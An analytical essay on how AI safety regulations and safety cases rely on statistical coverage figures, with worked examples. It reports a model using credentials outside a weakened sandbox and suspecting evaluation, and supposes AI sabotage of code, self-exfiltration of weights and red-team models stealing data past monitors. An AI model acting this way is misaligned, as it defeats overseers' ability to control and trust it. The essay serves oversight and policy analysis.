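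Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale ("systemic") risk, using either a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". They then define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known toxin. They may also add probabilities to the tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies set their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance.

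The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' safety policies with the code, describes this measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The chapter is less strict, since the measurable part is the model's capability and the company explains separately why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

A company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities and for people who get around the safeguards. The company also has to tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold, and it could state the assumption behind a coverage claim there. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the types of harmful request in its test set. If new types make up 5% of harmful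 requests, and the filter might miss all of them, its real coverage is at least 85.5%. The company could write that its justification would no longer hold if new types exceeded 5%, and reviewers could estimate that share every month.

The chapter mentions "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" only in a list of possible safeguards, alongside filters and restricted access, so no company has to provide them. Whatever safeguards a company picks must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. Coverage of randomly drawn requests doesn't establish that a safeguard is robust to such pressure.

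The AI Office also receives at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Five are enough to show what kind of text the testers used, but they give little evidence about whether the percentage is accurate. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, a random sample of five harmful requests will include no misses 59% of the time.

### American laws that enforce a developer's own thresholds

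California's *SB 53* (2025) requires companies with revenues above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from their largest models. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm's severity but not its probability, so each developer has to decide how likely a risk must be to count as "material".

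The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to recognise dangerous capabilities. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers nearly the same topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

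A percentage is therefore binding only if the developer chose to write it into its framework. If a developer promises that a filter will catch at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons on a named test, a result of 90% is a breach. The same result may not be a breach if the developer promised only "appropriate filters". This gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep numbers out of the framework, which seems to me the main weakness of these laws as a way of getting statistical evidence.

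Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer relied on the mixture certificate fitted to ToxiGen to advertise that its filter "blocks 90% of dangerous requests", a prosecutor could point out that Kezins and colleagues explicitly exclude weapons of mass destruction from that certificate.

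An Illinois act signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor's report has to state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls. An auditor can meet these requirements without measuring how often a filter fails.

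### Auditors without a standard

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the plan includes oversight by company boards and that the White House was considering whether to make the plan binding.

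In December, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the auditors will start before they have a common standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from an accreditation rule, but the question is fair because an auditor who doesn't know that a coverage claim depends on its input distribution could approve almost any percentage.

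| Rule | What a reviewer would check | Use of a certificate reading "90% coverage" |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Whether accuracy and robustness are "appropriate" | A metric to declare to buyers |
| EU code of practice | The company's case that its risks are acceptable | Evidence about one safeguard, alongside adversarial tests |
| California and New York | Public statements and compliance with the framework | Grounds for action if the company promised or advertised more |
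| Illinois | Compliance and internal controls | A material deviation if the framework sets a higher figure |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with standards due in January | Nothing yet to compare it with |

### How Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic combined measurements with judgement when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. It rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one test, in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer system. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

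The measured fall from 39% to 3.1% is large enough to matter. Going from 3.1% to "low" requires judgement, because the test scenarios aren't a sample of ordinary use and the percentage doesn't measure how much damage each breach would do. The real rate could be far below 3.1%, since Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose.

It could also be higher than the tests suggest. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, but if suspicion changes the model's behaviour, most of its clean test results are poor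 evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Anthropic also judged that the model hadn't crossed its higher biology risk threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. This threshold describes a capability, as the tiers in the EU code do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

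### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want developers to show much more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that a safety claim have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

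For an AI system that decides how much electricity each power station generates, the world model would consist of the equations for current in the network and a range of possible demand. The specification might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load. An absolute guarantee would cover every level of demand in the range, while a probabilistic one would use a distribution of demand to bound the chance of an overload. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both kinds, so their proposal doesn't require worst-case guarantees. The main difference from a filter certificate is that the specification concerns effects in the world, such as an overloaded line, rather than the score a network gives to a text.

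Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the best-known critique. A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion holds in the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having the complete rules such a proof would need, and that even with those rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Proving that an AI system won't help cause a pandemic, for instance, would require modeling how pathogens affect human bodies and what people would do with the system's answers.

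The cost of an imperfect model is easy to express:

> chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the world model is right + chance that it is wrong

If a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the total is still about 1%, and more work on the proof can't reduce it.

The framework partly answers this by letting its world models give ranges where precise probabilities aren't available. The grid model, for example, could allow any demand between two limits without estimating which levels are likely. Wider ranges make the model less likely to be wrong, but they also make the system more cautious. Tegmark and Omohundro, who helped write the proposal, had also argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) for proving things about machines that people design, such as chips that run a program only if it comes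 with a proof that it meets a specification. An engineer can build a chip to match a model, which nobody can do with a human body.

These answers are convincing for power grids and chips but don't help much with a chatbot, whose harmful effects depend on what its readers do. The British government's research agency ARIA has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The programme is also intended for systems whose physics engineers can model, such as energy networks, so success there wouldn't by itself produce a guarantee for a general-purpose language model.

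### Numerical limits on risk

A regulator could set a maximum probability of catastrophe, as aviation authorities do, and let developers choose how to show that they meet it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define such limits but use them mainly to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous. Decisions about a particular model would then rest mostly on these capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

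An invented example shows where the unreliability comes from. Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon from a model, its safeguards miss 10% of these attempts, and 1 in 1,000 of the successful ones leads to a catastrophe:

> 20 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.002, or one catastrophe in 500 years

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would require the safeguards to miss no more than 0.5% of attempts, which about 600 tests without a miss could support at 95% confidence. If the last factor were 1 in 100, the permitted miss rate would be 0.05%, and the developer would need about 6,000 such tests. The coverage claim supplies only the middle factor, and the other two are guesses about people that testing the filter cannot improve. Attackers who rephrase a blocked request would also raise the miss rate per person above the rate per request.

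I still think the calculation is worth publishing. A regulator can see from it that the disagreement is about the 1 in 1,000, which a rating of "low" would hide. The danger, as with aviation's figure, is that a company chooses the guess that meets the limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

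The state laws mostly require a company to publish its risk assessment and keep its own promises. An official with the power to block training would have to use the assessment to decide how much risk is too much. A company that disagreed would want to know the criterion, so the official would need either a numerical threshold or a defensible reason for not using one.

### Errors that a developer can absorb

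How useful a percentage is also depends on what happens after an error. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm, so that only average performance over a long period matters. A setting is high-stakes if a single bad decision can cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct it.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes to a company's code each day, and people review a random 5% of them. If the system starts to sabotage 2% of its changes, it will make 20 bad changes a day, and reviewers will see an average of one a day. Within three days, they will have about a 95% chance of having seen at least one. By then the code will contain about 60 bad changes, which the company can find and undo if it kept records. Coverage on average is enough here if the reviewers recognise sabotage when they see it.

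Suppose the same system gets one chance to copy its own weights to an outside computer. A review of a random 5% of actions has a 95% chance of missing the copying, and discovering it later doesn't bring the weights back. The state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so nearly everything they cover is high-stakes, and an average gives the least assurance in such cases.

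A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the system through debates in which one copy of a model points out flaws in another copy's answers. The case needs four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay that way in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The fourth claim is necessary because the training supports only the conclusion that the system is mostly honest.

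*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) deals with a high-stakes action, the theft of sensitive data by an AI system inside a company. A red team builds versions of the model that try to steal data, and the developer measures how often they get past the monitoring. The safety argument rests on the most effective attack the red team can find, rather than on how often the model would choose to steal in ordinary use.

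Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, an attempt of that kind succeeds at most 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a model that made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If monitoring catches every failed attempt and the company then shuts the model down, the model gets only one attempt, and the total risk stays at 1%. That figure applies only if the red team's attacks are at least as good as the model's own, which becomes harder to establish as models become more capable than the people testing them.
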